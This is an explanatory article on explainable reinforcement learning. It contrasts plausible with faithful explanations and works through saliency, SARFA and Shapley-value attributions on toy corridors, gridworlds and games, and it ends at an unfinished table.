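# Do explanations of reinforcement learning agents match human intuition, and does a match show that they are true?

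## What does it mean for an explanation to match human intuition?

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, called the agent, learns by trial and error in a world called the environment. At each step the agent receives some information about the environment, takes an action and gets a reward, a number that rates the outcome. Training adjusts the agent to maximize its total reward. Agents trained this way play Go and Atari games and control robots. Most of them are neural networks, and nobody can tell from a network's weights why it made a particular move. Researchers in explainable reinforcement learning try to find the reasons. *A Survey of Explainable Reinforcement Learning* (Saulières, 2026) reviewed more than 250 papers in the field.

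Suppose a paper explains an agent's move in a video game with a heat map of the screen, and the map marks the ball in red. The map looks sensible because any human player would watch the ball, and researchers often count that in its favour. Whether they should depends on which two things they have compared.

### A corridor with a goal and some lava

A simple invented example is enough to introduce the vocabulary. An agent moves along a corridor of five cells. One end cell holds a goal, which gives a reward of 1, and the other holds lava, which gives a reward of -1. The run ends when the agent reaches either one. The goal is at the right end in some runs and at the left end in others.

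OpenAI's *Part 1*, the opening page of an online introduction to reinforcement learning, distinguishes a state, a complete description of the environment, from an observation, which may leave things out. The state of the corridor includes the agent's exact cell. The agent's observation has only two yes/no features, "goal to the right" and "lava to the left". In training, the goal and lava are always at opposite ends, so the two features are either both true or both false.

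A policy is the rule an agent uses to turn an observation into an action. It is usually a neural network, but here the rule is just to step right if the goal is to the right and left otherwise. The lava feature is an input to the policy but has no effect on the action. The agent still never touches the lava in training, because every step towards the goal is also a step away from the lava.

A trajectory is a recorded sequence of observations, actions and rewards. If the agent starts in the middle cell with the goal on its right, the trajectory has two entries: both features true, step right, reward 0; then both features true, step right, reward 1. The return is the sum of the rewards along a trajectory, often with a discount factor γ between 0 and 1 that shrinks later rewards. A value function gives the return to expect from a state *s*, or from taking an action *a* in that state, if the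 agent follows its policy π from then on:

$$V^{\pi}(s) = \mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_{t} \gamma^{t} r_t \,\Big|\, s_0 = s\Big], \qquad Q^{\pi}(s,a) = \mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_{t} \gamma^{t} r_t \,\Big|\, s_0 = s,\ a_0 = a\Big]$$

With γ = 0.9, the middle cell has a value of 0.9, because the reward arrives on the second step. If the agent first steps left and then follows its policy, the reward arrives on the fourth step, and *Q* for that detour is 0.9³, or about 0.73. A real agent has to learn these numbers, so what it has is an estimate. (The corridor agent could not even represent them exactly. Its two features look the same from all three inner cells, so its estimate would be some average over the three.)

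### Explaining a decision afterwards

Some researchers build policies that a person can read directly, such as small decision trees. Others train the agent first and then produce a post-hoc explanation of its decision, without changing the agent. In *A Survey of Explainable Reinforcement Learning*, Milani, Topin and colleagues (2022) sorted the field by the part of the agent that an explanation addresses. Explanations in one group attribute an action to features of the current observation, and those in another attribute it to the training experiences that shaped the policy.

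An attribution over features scores each feature by its contribution to the decision. When the features are pixels or objects in an image, researchers often show the scores as a heat map, called a saliency map. *Explain Your Move* (Puri, Verma and colleagues, 2019) describes a common way to make these maps. Researchers alter one feature, such as by removing a piece from a chessboard, then query the agent again and score the feature by how much the agent's values change. For the corridor agent, the whole explanation would be two numbers, one for the goal and one for the lava.

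Even with only two numbers, someone has to decide what an observation looks like with the lava "removed". Sarpong and Commey (2026), in *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, conclude from a corpus of 105 works that every method of this kind relies on such assumptions, and that a score can be interpreted only relative to them.

Attribution to training trajectories gives a different sort of answer, such as that the agent stepped right because of certain earlier runs. *TREX* (2026) explains that these methods credit whole trajectories, rather than single data points as in work on other kinds of model, because an agent's decision typically results from a sequence of past experiences. In *'Explaining RL Decisions with Trajectories'*, Abdel Sadek, Nulli and colleagues (2024) re-examined one such method, proposed by Deshmukh and colleagues in 2023. The method groups similar trajectories into clusters,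 retrains the agent with one cluster left out at a time, and looks for the cluster whose absence changes the decision.

### Expectation, explanation, policy

"What the agent attends to" is a figure of speech, and people use it for three things that can differ. The first is what a person expects the agent to watch. Someone who looks at the corridor will probably expect it to watch the lava, since lava is the dangerous part. The second is which of the two features the explanation's calculation scores higher. The third is the feature the policy depends on, meaning the one that changes the action when someone flips it alone. For this policy, that feature is the goal.

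An explanation is plausible if it matches what the person expects, and faithful if it matches what the policy depends on. An explanation that attributes the corridor agent's decision to the lava is plausible but unfaithful. *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* (Jacovi and Goldberg, 2020) made the distinction in this form, for language-processing systems. Jacovi and Goldberg credited earlier work by Herman and by Wiegreffe and Pinter, and complained that many researchers conflated plausibility with faithfulness.

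Jacovi and Goldberg themselves define plausibility a little more broadly, as how convincing people find an explanation. This differs slightly from matching what people expect, because an explanation can persuade someone who would never have expected it. Researchers still commonly measure plausibility by agreement with human answers. *ERASER* (2019), a benchmark for language models that give the passages supporting their answers, states that agreement with the passages people chose does not establish that the model relied on them.

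In a study reported in *Can you see how I learn?* (2025), people watched agents learn and described what they thought was happening. They tended to assume that the agent had the task's goals, whether or not it did, and to describe its learning as something like human deliberation. So a person's expectations of an agent probably reflect the task and how that person would approach it, and they may contain no information about the agent's network.

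We can see all the combinations by adding a second policy to the corridor, which steps right if the lava is to the left and otherwise steps left. It takes the same action as the goal policy in every training state. With the person's expectation fixed on the lava, there are four cases.

| The policy depends on | The explanation credits | Plausible? | Faithful? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lava | Lava | Yes | Yes |
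| Goal | Lava | Yes | No |
| Goal | Goal | No | Yes |
| Lava | Goal | No | No |

In the two plausible cases, the person sees the same training behaviour and the same scores, and is equally satisfied. But if the lava were between the agent and the goal, with both to the agent's right, the lava policy would step left and survive, while the goal policy would walk into the lava. The person could not have told the two policies apart from the match between explanation and expectation.

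A designer most needs the faithful but implausible explanation here, because it shows that the agent ignores the lava. A researcher who ranks explanation methods by plausibility would give it a low score. In the last case, the agent works as the person hoped, but an unfaithful explanation makes it look broken.

Jacovi and Goldberg regard a plausible but unfaithful explanation as possibly the worst outcome. In their example, a judge sees a program's forecast that a defendant will reoffend, together with an explanation, and assumes the explanation reflects the program's actual reasoning. Milani and colleagues similarly warn that agents' fluent verbal rationalisations may increase people's trust without giving them any grounds for it. *Aligning Faithful Interpretations with their Social Attribution* (2020) describes plausibility as an incentive of the explainer and treats its pursuit in AI explanations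 as an ethical issue.

### Why people cannot simply judge faithfulness

Jacovi and Goldberg argue that researchers should not ask people to judge whether an explanation is faithful, because anyone who understood the model well enough to judge would not need the explanation. They also reject scoring explanations against human-provided correct answers, because a good method should explain a model's mistakes as well as its successes. The first argument seems right for a trained network, but it does not quite hold for toy cases. Whoever wrote the corridor policy by hand knows what it depends on and can use that knowledge to check an explanation method.

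Faithfulness is also hard to test. Jacovi and Goldberg found that existing tests rest on a few unstated assumptions, including that two models make the same predictions if and only if they reason in the same way. This assumption can mislead a test that doesn't cover every observation. In the corridor, the goal policy and the lava policy agree on every training state and differ only on the two observations that training never produced. Two yes/no features give only four observations, so a test can check them all, but a screen full of pixels has too many to check, so a test has to rely on a sample.

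Partly for this reason, Jacovi and Goldberg argue against treating faithfulness as all or nothing. An explanation simplifies the model, so it will be wrong somewhere, and a single counterexample proves little about its usefulness. They would rather know how faithful a method is, for which models and on which inputs. That is still unsettled. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), a thesis that keeps the same distinction, notes that researchers assess faithfulness through proxy measures whose results can vary across tasks and models.

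### Two kinds of right answer

Researchers can score an explanation against either of two standards. The task ground truth is the set of features that matter for solving the task well. The model ground truth is the set of features that the trained policy uses, rightly or wrongly. Miró-Nicolau, Spinnato and Guidotti (2026), in *A Synthetic Ground-Truth Framework for the Evaluation of Explainable AI Methods*, make the same distinction for classifiers and choose the model's behaviour as the standard, even where the model relies on a spurious correlation.

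The lava is part of the task ground truth because an agent must know where it is to survive every arrangement of the corridor. It is not part of the goal policy's model ground truth, so a person who expects the agent to watch the lava is wrong about the agent, even though they understand what the task requires.

In *True to the Model or True to the Data?*, Chen, Janizek and colleagues (2020) created the same situation with real health records. They trained a linear model on survey data from 25,535 people to predict death within five years. The model received age, income, blood pressure and waist circumference, but not body mass index. They then computed attributions in two ways. The first broke the statistical links between features and gave body mass index no credit, as one would want for a feature the model did not receive. The second kept those links and gave body mass index some credit,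 because it correlates with features the model did use. In the corridor, where the link is perfect, the second method would split the credit equally between goal and lava.

In another experiment, Chen and colleagues simulated a drug response that depended on 40 of 1,000 genes. The second version, which respects correlations, recovered more of the 40, so it suits a biologist looking for genes, who cares about the task ground truth. Someone denied a loan by a bank's model needs the model ground truth, and so does anyone asking why an agent moved as it did. Chen and colleagues recommend staying true to the model wherever the aim is to explain the model.

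### What researchers use as human evidence

The easiest evidence of a match to obtain is the author's own judgement. *Exploratory Not Explanatory* (Atrey, Clary and Jensen, 2019) surveyed 90 papers and found that 11 of them used saliency maps as evidence for a total of 46 claims about agents. All 46 claims were based on reading the bright regions as the agent's focus, and 40 also included a story about what the policy had learned. Only 3 had further or more direct experimental support. One claim was that an agent had noticed a diver and "misunderstood" it as an enemy, and it is hard to think of an observation that would refute this. The survey is old by the field's standards, and habits may have improved since, but the temptation to interpret maps this way is general. People sort a game into objects and causes, and they readily read the same ones into a heat map.

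With eye tracking, researchers don't have to rely on their own judgment of what matches human intuition. They record where human players look and compare the recording with the agent's saliency map. However, a person may play the game quite differently from the agent.

Expert marking collects considered opinions. Puri and colleagues had three strong chess players (rated above 2200) mark the pieces that were important for the correct move in 100 puzzles, then judged saliency maps against the majority vote. The maps explained moves by Stockfish, a chess program. The experts' marks are very good evidence about the task ground truth, meaning which pieces matter for the correct move, but they cannot show how Stockfish arrived at the move.

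To test whether training trajectories match human intuition as explanations, researchers have shown participants an action and asked them to pick the trajectory that they think best explains it. Deshmukh and colleagues claimed that people pick correctly. Abdel Sadek and colleagues repeated the exercise and judged the original experiment too limited to support that claim.

Predictions are a different kind of evidence because they are checked against what the model does. In forward simulation, which Jacovi and Goldberg trace to Doshi-Velez and Kim, participants get the input and the explanation, but no access to the model, and have to say what the model will decide. An unfaithful explanation can still lead to correct predictions. For example, someone who is told that the corridor agent steers by the lava will correctly predict every move it makes in training.

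## How do attribution methods score what an agent observes?

To score a feature, a researcher must choose a value to replace it with, because a neural network needs a number at every input. The researcher must also choose which output of the agent to explain: the probability of the chosen action, its Q-value, or the value of the state. Gradient saliency, blurring, SARFA and Shapley values differ in these choices, and the corridor agent is small enough to work out each method's scores by hand. In the calculations below, the goal is to the right and the lava is to the left, so both features are true and the agent steps right.

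### Gradients

Gradient saliency uses the smallest possible change. If $f(x)$ is the output to explain for the observation $x$, the score of feature $i$ is the size of the derivative:

$$S_i(x) = \left|\frac{\partial f(x)}{\partial x_i}\right|$$

Researchers also call this Jacobian saliency, after the table of derivatives for a function with several outputs. It takes very little compute, because one backward pass through the network gives the derivatives for every pixel. Sarpong and Commey point out that a feature the function does not depend on always scores zero. But a feature can also matter a great deal and still score near zero if the function is flat at the current input, a problem usually called saturation.

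The corridor policy is a rule with no useful derivative, so suppose a network implements it. The network computes a logit (a raw score) $z = 10g - 5$, where $g$ is 1 if the goal is to the right and 0 otherwise, and converts it into a probability of stepping right, $1/(1+e^{-z})$. That probability is 0.993 when $g$ is 1 and 0.007 when $g$ is 0, so the goal decides the action. But at $g = 1$ the derivative of the probability with respect to $g$ is only about 0.07, because the curve is nearly flat there, while the derivative of the logit is 10. The lava's derivative is zero in both cases. Gradient maps of the probability will therefore be faintest for the agent's most confident decisions.

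In *Visualizing and Understanding Atari Agents*, Greydanus, Koul and colleagues (2018) raised two objections to gradients. The first was that the maps looked poor, but this concerns only plausibility, since a scattered map could accurately describe a network that is sensitive to scattered pixels. The second, more serious objection was that moving an image in the direction of the gradient tends to produce an unrealistic image, so the gradient may describe the network's response to changes that never occur in the game.

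Some methods patch the gradient, for example by averaging it over many noisy copies of the input. *Attention Trajectories as a Diagnostic Axis for Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2025) also lists a separate family, layer-wise relevance propagation, which divides the output score among the neurons of each earlier layer in turn until it reaches the pixels. The rules for dividing the score keep the total constant.

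### Blurring part of the screen

Greydanus and colleagues' alternative was to blur a small region of the screen and measure what changed. Their Atari agents each had a network that output both a policy and an estimate of the state's value. For the current frame $I_t$ and a pixel location $(i,j)$, the altered frame is

$$\Phi(I_t, i, j) = I_t \odot \big(1 - M(i,j)\big) + A(I_t) \odot M(i,j)$$

Here $A(I_t)$ is a blurred copy of the whole frame, $\odot$ multiplies pixel by pixel, and $M(i,j)$ is a mask that peaks at the location and fades out around it. The result is blurry near $(i,j)$ and sharp elsewhere. The researcher then runs the network on the original frames $I_{1:t}$ and on the same sequence with only the last frame altered, $I'_{1:t}$, and computes two scores:

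$$S_\pi = \tfrac{1}{2}\big\lVert \pi_u(I_{1:t}) - \pi_u(I'_{1:t}) \big\rVert^2, \qquad S_V = \tfrac{1}{2}\big( V(I_{1:t}) - V(I'_{1:t}) \big)^2$$

where $\pi_u$ is the list of logits, one per action. Repeating this across the screen gives one map for the policy and another for the value. Every location needs its own run of the network, so Greydanus and colleagues scored only every fifth pixel in each direction. On their 80 by 80 frames that means 256 altered frames rather than 6,400.

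They chose a blur because a cruder replacement adds information as well as removing it. A grey square, for example, has edges and a colour, and might raise an image classifier's confidence that the image shows an elephant. Blurring the ball in Pong only spreads its pixels out, which should give the policy less precise information about where the ball is.

The formula can also miss information that the agent uses. Blurring a patch of plain background leaves it unchanged, so empty space scores zero even if the agent depends on its being empty. Earlier frames stay sharp, so an agent with memory can still use what it saw in them. Greydanus and colleagues' Pong agent had memory, and as it lined up a winning shot, its map showed very little besides its own paddle, not even the ball. They took this as evidence that the agent was exploiting the game's fully predictable movements. That may be right,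 but an agent that was tracking the ball closely would produce the same map if it had already seen enough of the ball in earlier frames.

A yes/no feature can't be blurred, so the nearest equivalent for the corridor agent is to switch it to false. Switching the goal feature changes the action probabilities from (0, 1) to (1, 0), so its policy score, computed on probabilities, is ½(1 + 1) = 1. Switching the lava feature changes nothing, so it scores 0. On the value map, both features could score 0, even though the goal feature determines every step. If runs start in the middle cell, the corridor is symmetrical and the two observations that occur in training have the same value, so a value network could learn a single constant.

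Greydanus and colleagues used logits in $S_\pi$, rather than probabilities, because the maps came out sharper. Adding the same amount to every logit raises $S_\pi$ but leaves the probabilities unchanged, so a patch can light up on the "policy" map without affecting the policy. They also chose what to measure partly by how the maps looked, so plausibility influenced the method before anyone had tested it on people.

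### Scoring one action at a time

Puri and colleagues objected that these scores pool the changes in all the actions. In their example, a chess position, Stockfish plays a bishop move that traps a rook and a queen. White's own queen has no part in the tactic, but removing it sharply lowers the value of the state, so it gets a high score. Removing a black pawn improves another bishop move, which changes the policy even though the value of the move that Stockfish chose stays the same.

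Their method, SARFA (Specific and Relevant Feature Attribution), needs only the agent's Q-values. The researcher removes a feature to turn state $s$ into $s'$, and keeps only the actions that are legal in both. A softmax turns the Q-values into shares that add up to 1, and specificity is the drop in the share of the chosen action $\hat a$:

$$P(s,\hat a) = \frac{e^{Q(s,\hat a)}}{\sum_a e^{Q(s,a)}}, \qquad \Delta p = P(s,\hat a) - P(s',\hat a)$$

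If every Q-value falls by the same amount, as it roughly does for the queen, $\Delta p$ is about zero. For relevance, the researcher computes the shares again with the chosen action left out, giving a distribution $P_{\text{rem}}$ over the alternatives, and measures how far removing the feature reshuffles them:

$$D_{KL} = D_{KL}\big(P_{\text{rem}}(s') \,\Vert\, P_{\text{rem}}(s)\big), \qquad K = \frac{1}{1 + D_{KL}}, \qquad S = \frac{2K\Delta p}{K + \Delta p}$$

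$D_{KL}$ is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of the difference between two distributions, which is zero when they are identical. $K$ is therefore 1 if the relative probabilities of the alternatives stay the same, and shrinks towards 0 as they diverge from their original values. The final score is the harmonic mean of $K$ and $\Delta p$, which is low if either is low.

For example, suppose the chosen move has a Q-value of 2, two alternatives have 1 each, and the state's value is the Q-value of the best move. The table compares SARFA with the value score $S_V$ and with the plain drop in the chosen move's Q-value, which Iyer and colleagues used in 2018.

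| Piece removed | What happens to the Q-values | Value score | Drop in chosen Q | SARFA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Queen | All three fall by 1 | 0.5 | 1 | 0 |
| Pawn | One alternative rises by 1 | 0 | 0 | 0.26 |
| Knight | The chosen move falls by 2 | 0.5 | 2 | 0.59 |

The value score cannot separate the queen from the knight, the piece that makes the move work, but SARFA separates them clearly. SARFA does less well with the pawn, which Puri and colleagues say should not count. Removing the pawn makes an alternative move better, so the chosen move's share falls, and $K$ (0.90 here) hardly discounts that drop. Whether the pawn should count is debatable. If the question is why the agent preferred this move to the others, a pawn that weakens one of them seems like part of the answer.

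The corridor agent has only two actions. Leaving out the chosen one leaves a single alternative, whose share is always 1, so $K$ is always 1 and only specificity affects the score. In the middle cell, stepping right has a Q-value of 0.9 and stepping left about 0.73. If switching the goal feature swaps these values, $\Delta p$ is 0.085 and the goal's SARFA score is 0.16. Multiplying all the rewards by ten raises the score to 0.82, although the agent would behave identically. Because of the softmax, SARFA scores depend on the units of reward, so comparing them across agents or games is risky.

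### Shapley values of a policy

Removing one feature at a time can miss features that substitute for each other. If an agent steps right when either of two signals is on, and both are on, then switching off either one doesn't change the action, so both score zero. Shapley values avoid this by considering every combination of features.

Shapley values come from a 1953 game theory paper by Lloyd Shapley on how to divide a joint payoff fairly among players. *A Theoretical Framework for Explaining Reinforcement Learning with Shapley Values* (Beechey, Smith and Şimşek, 2025) illustrates them with a parliament of 100 members in which two parties have 49 seats each and a third has 2. Any two parties can pass a vote together, but none can alone, so each has a Shapley value of one third despite their different numbers of seats.

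To explain an action, the features become the players and the payoff is the probability of that action. Let $F$ be the set of all $n$ features, and let $v(C)$ be the probability of the action when only the features in the set $C$ are known. The score of feature $i$ is

$$\phi_i = \sum_{C \subseteq F \setminus \{i\}} \frac{|C|!\,(n - |C| - 1)!}{n!}\,\big[v(C \cup \{i\}) - v(C)\big]$$

The score for feature $i$ is the average change in the probability when that feature is revealed, taken over all the orders in which the features can be revealed one at a time.

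Shapley proved that this is the only rule that meets four conditions. The scores add up to the difference between knowing every feature and knowing none (efficiency). Two features that always make the same difference get the same score (symmetry). A feature that never makes a difference gets zero (nullity). If an agent follows one policy part of the time and another the rest, its scores are the average of the two policies' scores, weighted by how often it follows each (linearity).

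The conditions do not settle the matter, because they all concern $v$, which the policy does not specify. A trained network gives an action for a complete observation, so the researcher has to decide what it would do with only part of one. For the corridor agent, suppose each feature is true half the time. One option is to treat the features as independent and set the missing one to true or false with equal probability. Another is to fill it in from the states the agent visits, where the two features always have the same value. The table gives the probability of stepping right under both options.

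| Features known | Missing feature drawn independently | Missing feature filled in from visited states |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Goal only | 1 | 1 |
| Lava only | 0.5 | 1 |
| Both | 1 | 1 |

There are two orders in which to reveal two features, so each score is the average of two differences. With independent draws,

$$\phi_{\text{goal}} = \tfrac{1}{2}\big[(1 - 0.5) + (1 - 0.5)\big] = 0.5, \qquad \phi_{\text{lava}} = \tfrac{1}{2}\big[(0.5 - 0.5) + (1 - 1)\big] = 0$$

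With the missing feature filled in from visited states,

$$\phi_{\text{goal}} = \tfrac{1}{2}\big[(1 - 0.5) + (1 - 1)\big] = 0.25, \qquad \phi_{\text{lava}} = \tfrac{1}{2}\big[(1 - 0.5) + (1 - 1)\big] = 0.25$$

The disagreement comes entirely from the "lava only" row. If the lava is only ever to the left when the goal is to the right, an agent that knows the lava is to the left will certainly step right. So the lava gets half the credit, although the policy never reads it. The scores obey all four conditions in both cases. They add up to 0.5 rather than 1 because they account only for the difference from the agent's average behaviour.

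A third option is to replace each missing feature with a fixed placeholder, such as "false". The coalition values, reading down the table, are then 0, 1, 0 and 1, so the goal scores 1 and the lava 0. These scores look like the best so far, but the method can't explain the agent's step to the left in the mirror-image state. Both features are already false there, so removing them changes nothing and both score 0.

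### The case for each way of filling in

The independent version has the advantage of giving zero to anything the policy ignores. Sarpong and Commey consider it the natural choice for debugging. They report that Janzing, Minorics and Blöbaum recommend it for almost every purpose because they argue that the other version confuses association with causation. Many people have also used the independent version without deliberately choosing it. In *Explaining Reinforcement Learning with Shapley Values* (2023), Beechey, Smith and Şimşek noted that earlier work on agents applied SHAP, a popular software package whose approximations all assumed independent features.

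The drawback of drawing features independently is that it queries the policy on observations that never occur. Beechey and colleagues use the visited-states version for this reason, arguing in their 2025 paper that when features are linked, independent draws can produce combinations that correspond to no valid state, and that nobody can interpret a policy's response to those. They also prove that averaging over visited states gives the closest approximation to the original policy, in mean squared error, that is possible from the known features alone. They think the zero scores matter less than they seem to, because a neural network usually makes some use of every input, and a truly ignored feature is rare outside contrived examples.

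A state the agent has never visited may still be possible. The independent version queries the corridor agent on "goal to the right, lava not to the left", which is the untrained arrangement with the lava in the agent's way. This is a valid corridor, and the one where the designer most needs to know what the agent will do. The corridor is contrived, though, and invalid states are a fair worry for images, where a frame stitched together from two others may show a game with two balls.

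The point about ignored features does not justify the visited-states version either. Its coalition values depend only on what the policy does in the states it visits, so any two policies that agree there get identical scores. The lava policy, which does steer by the lava, would also get 0.25 and 0.25. Beechey and colleagues get the same numbers for a car that turns as a road sign directs and ignores the distance printed on it. They describe the two features as equally informative about the action, which is the right way to read these scores, because they measure what an observer could infer from each feature. Independent draws are better for finding out what the policy itself depends on, at least where the resulting observations make sense. Chen and colleagues' advice to stay true to the model supports the same choice.

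The differences between versions of the Shapley value matter mainly because authors don't always state which one they computed. According to Sarpong and Commey, Sundararajan and Najmi counted at least four different quantities called the Shapley value in this literature and showed that they give different results even on simple examples.

### Explaining an action, its outcome or a prediction

The choice of which output to explain matters as much for Shapley values as for saliency maps. Beechey and colleagues distinguish an agent's behaviour (the action), its outcome (the return it then collects) and a prediction of that return. They define the outcome version using the return the agent would get if features were hidden from it whenever it was in the state being explained, but it could see everything in other states.

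In the corridor, the results differ greatly between cells. Without the goal feature, and with independent draws, the agent steps left or right at random. In the middle cell, a wrong step only delays the agent. The expected return falls from 0.9 to about 0.76, so the goal contributes 0.14 to the outcome. In the cell next to the lava, a wrong step ends the run with a reward of -1. The expected return falls from 0.81 to about -0.1, so the goal contributes 0.91. Its contribution to the *action* is 0.5 in both cells. All three contributions are valid answers to the question of how important the goal is to the agent.

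If the value network has learned a constant, neither feature contributes to the prediction. By contrast, in 2023 Beechey and colleagues found non-zero scores for a value function in a gridworld where the best action was the same in every state.

Shi, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Explaining Reinforcement Learning*, explain a different quantity, the gap in Q-value between the action the agent took and an alternative. This suits people who want to know why the agent chose one action over another, which is often what they mean when they ask why. In the middle cell, the gap is 0.17.

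### What exact values cost, and how to approximate them

The corridor example needed four coalition values. With $n$ features there are $2^n$ coalition values, each an average over the states, so the computation for one explanation grows as $2^n$ times the number of states. Sarpong and Commey regard exact calculation as generally infeasible above about 20 features, which already give more than a million coalitions. An Atari frame has thousands of pixels, so it is far above that limit if each pixel is treated as a feature.

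Using fewer features makes the Shapley sum manageable. In *ReShap*, Qian, Guo and Zhao (2026) used a neural network to compress stacks of Atari frames into 16 numbers, then attributed the policy's actions to those numbers. The scores therefore belong to 16 learned quantities rather than to a ghost or a pellet, so a person has no obvious expectation to compare them with. One of their Ms. Pac-Man agents took the same action throughout the recorded runs, and its scores were all close to zero. This is correct, because Shapley values divide up an agent's departure from its average, and an agent that always does the same thing never departs from it.

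*Approximating Shapley Explanations in Reinforcement Learning* (Beechey and Şimşek, 2025) introduces FastSVERL, which keeps the original features and trains two neural networks to approximate the calculation. The first network learns the coalition values. It receives a state with some features masked and is trained to predict the probability that the policy gives to an action in the full state. Different states can look the same once masked, so the best it can do is predict the average probability over those states, which is exactly the visited-states value of $v(C)$. The second network learns the scores themselves. It is trained so that its scores for any set of features $C$ add up to approximately $v(C) - v(\emptyset)$, and a final correction makes the sum exact for the full set. After training, a single run of this second network produces the scores for any state.

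Beechey and Şimşek tested this on small versions of the code-breaking game Mastermind. The smallest had 8 features and 53 states, so they could calculate the exact values to compare against, and the mean squared error of the approximations fell below 0.01. Errors in the coalition network carried over into the scores. They could drop that network and use one randomly drawn state in place of each average. This made each step noisier, but it halved the total training time and was as accurate as using exact coalition values.

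In the largest version, with 36 features and at least 280 billion states, both networks still converged after roughly as many training updates as in the versions with 24 and 30 features. This is an advance on 20 features, but still far short of raw pixels. The method also needs a good sample of the states the agent visits, which is hard to get when states are continuous. Because it approximates the visited-states version, even a perfectly trained FastSVERL would give the lava 0.25 for the corridor agent.

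Nobody can calculate the true scores for the largest game, so a low training loss there shows only that the scores fit the coalition network's approximations. Beechey and Şimşek looked at one explanation instead. In it, the recent guesses that were enough to narrow down the code scored highest, and the unused rows of the board scored about zero. They said this appeared to match a logical strategy for the game.

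## What can be checked in an environment small enough to know the answer?

Beechey and Şimşek could check their scores against exact values in the smallest version of Mastermind, but not in the largest. Researchers often test explanation methods in small environments because right answers are easier to find there. The usual choices are board games, gridworlds (boards of cells that an agent crosses one step at a time) and two physics simulations. In CartPole, the agent pushes a cart left or right to keep a pole balanced on it. In Lunar Lander, the agent fires thrusters to set a spacecraft down on a landing pad.

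In a small gridworld, a researcher can list every state and compute the best action in each. One common method, value iteration, guesses every state's value, then repeatedly updates the guesses from the rewards and the values of neighbouring states until they settle. Connect Four has far more states, but perfect solvers exist, so researchers can still compare an agent's moves with the best ones. CartPole and Lunar Lander have continuous states, which nobody can list. Understanding the physics gives people expectations about a good policy, but not an exact answer.

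A researcher can also write the policy by hand, as with the corridor agent, and so know the model ground truth for certain. Miró-Nicolau and colleagues note, however, that hand-written rules suit only explanation methods that work from inputs and outputs. Methods that need a network's internals can't be tested this way, because there is no network.

Another check is to add a useless feature, such as a random number, to the observation and see whether the explanation scores it zero. This is more reliable for a hand-written policy than for a trained network, which may have learned to respond to the number even though it is useless for the task. In that case, a faithful explanation should give the number some credit.

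### A gridworld where the agent always goes north

In 2023, Beechey and colleagues used a board with two columns and three rows. The agent starts in either of the bottom cells, and both top cells are goals. The reward is -1 for every step and +10 for reaching a goal, with no discounting. The agent observes its column, x, and its row, y. The best action in every cell is to go north.

Suppose a researcher applies Shapley values to the agent's Q-value for going north. That Q-value is 8 in the bottom row, where the agent needs two steps, and 9 in the middle row. For an agent in the bottom-left cell, each coalition's value is the average Q-value over the visited states that match the known features.

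| Features known | Average Q-value of going north |
|---|---|
| None | 8.5 |
| x only | 8.5 |
| y only | 8 |
| Both | 8 |

Revealing y lowers the average by 0.5 whether or not x is already known, so y scores -0.5 and x scores 0. In the middle row, y scores +0.5.

Beechey and colleagues object that human intuition gives y a contribution of zero, because the agent goes north whatever it observes. This intuition can be proved in one step, since hiding a feature cannot change the action and therefore cannot change the return. Most appeals to intuition in this field have much weaker support.

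The score of -0.5 is still correct as a description of how the Q-value depends on the row. It doesn't show that seeing the row makes the agent perform worse, because it describes what the value function predicts rather than how well the agent does, which is the subject of the proof.

Their second example is a Tic-Tac-Toe position in which the opponent has two marks in a line, and the agent must block the third square or lose. A person would say that those two marks matter most, but the Shapley values of the state's value are zero for all nine squares. Both players play perfectly, so every game ends in a draw. The predicted return is therefore zero in every state, and hiding squares cannot change it.

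### Scoring the return instead

To fix this, Beechey and colleagues scored features by the return the agent collects, which is the outcome version from the previous section. In the state they wanted to explain, they hid some features from the agent, which then acted according to its average behaviour over the visited states that look the same without those features.

In the north-only gridworld, every such average is still "go north", so both features score zero. In Tic-Tac-Toe, an agent that cannot see the opponent's two marks may fail to block, and those marks get the highest scores. These results agree with intuition, but they are weak evidence for the remedy because the same two examples motivated it. Beechey and colleagues concede that a constant policy or a constant value is unusual. They also compared the two kinds of score in every state of a randomly built 80-state gridworld and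 found persistent differences.

Another of their gridworlds is a better test. The best action is east in one starting cell and north in every other cell that the agent visits. They reasoned that x (the column) should matter more than y (the row) in the "east" cell, because the column determines the best action, while the row only makes east more likely. In the other starting cell, knowing only the row should hurt, because it makes east more likely there too, although the best action is north. The scores had the expected order and signs, and x scored exactly twice as high as y in the "east" cell.

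The factor of two goes beyond what intuition could supply, but a short calculation reproduces it. Suppose the agent passes through the "east" cell in half its runs and through three "north" cells in every run. With nothing known, it then steps east with probability 1/7, and with only the row known, 1/3. If each wrong step just wastes a fixed amount of time and brings the agent back, it makes six wrong steps on average with nothing known, two when it knows the row, and none when it knows the column. The Shapley formula then gives

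$$\phi_x \propto \tfrac{1}{2}\big[(6-0) + (2-0)\big] = 4, \qquad \phi_y \propto \tfrac{1}{2}\big[(6-2) + (0-0)\big] = 2$$

Under the same assumptions, applying the formula to the *probability* of stepping east gives a ratio of eight to one. Both ratios agree with the intuition that x matters more than y, so a researcher cannot use that intuition to determine which quantity the method has measured.

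### When the score is a surprise

Some of the 2023 results did not match expectations. In Taxi, an agent fetches a passenger and drives them to a destination. Beechey and colleagues expected the destination not to help before the pick-up, but its score was negative. They kept the score and changed their expectation after finding that an agent that knows the destination but not the passenger's location is more likely to drive towards the destination, which is the wrong way.

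In the north-only gridworld, by contrast, they had counted a mismatch against the method. The two decisions are consistent if they differ because the expectation was proved in the gridworld but was only an impression in Taxi. But the paper's summary, that the explanations "match and supplement human intuition", leaves out this difference. If a mismatch can always count as a supplement, no result could count against the explanations.

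They were more careful with a surprising result in Minesweeper. Their version had 16 squares and two hidden mines. In one position, the two unopened squares over the mines had negative scores. They guessed that seeing that a square is unopened makes the agent more likely to open it. To test this, they computed Shapley values for the probability of opening each square, and the values were positive, as they should be if the guess was right. They warn that people naturally read too much into such scores, and that anyone who proposes a reason for a score should test that reason separately.

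### One feature, three answers

In 2025, Beechey and colleagues generalised the argument into a framework with separate calculations for behaviour, outcomes and predictions. Their small examples show how much the three results can differ for a single feature.

In one example, the car that follows road signs reaches a junction where the sign points right, but the left-hand route is equally short. In another example, an agent plays Mastermind with two-letter codes made of A and B. It has guessed AA and learned that one letter is in the right place, so the code must be AB or BA. The table shows both examples alongside the north-only gridworld, with missing features filled in from visited states.

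| Feature | Behaviour | Outcome | Prediction |
|---|---|---|---|
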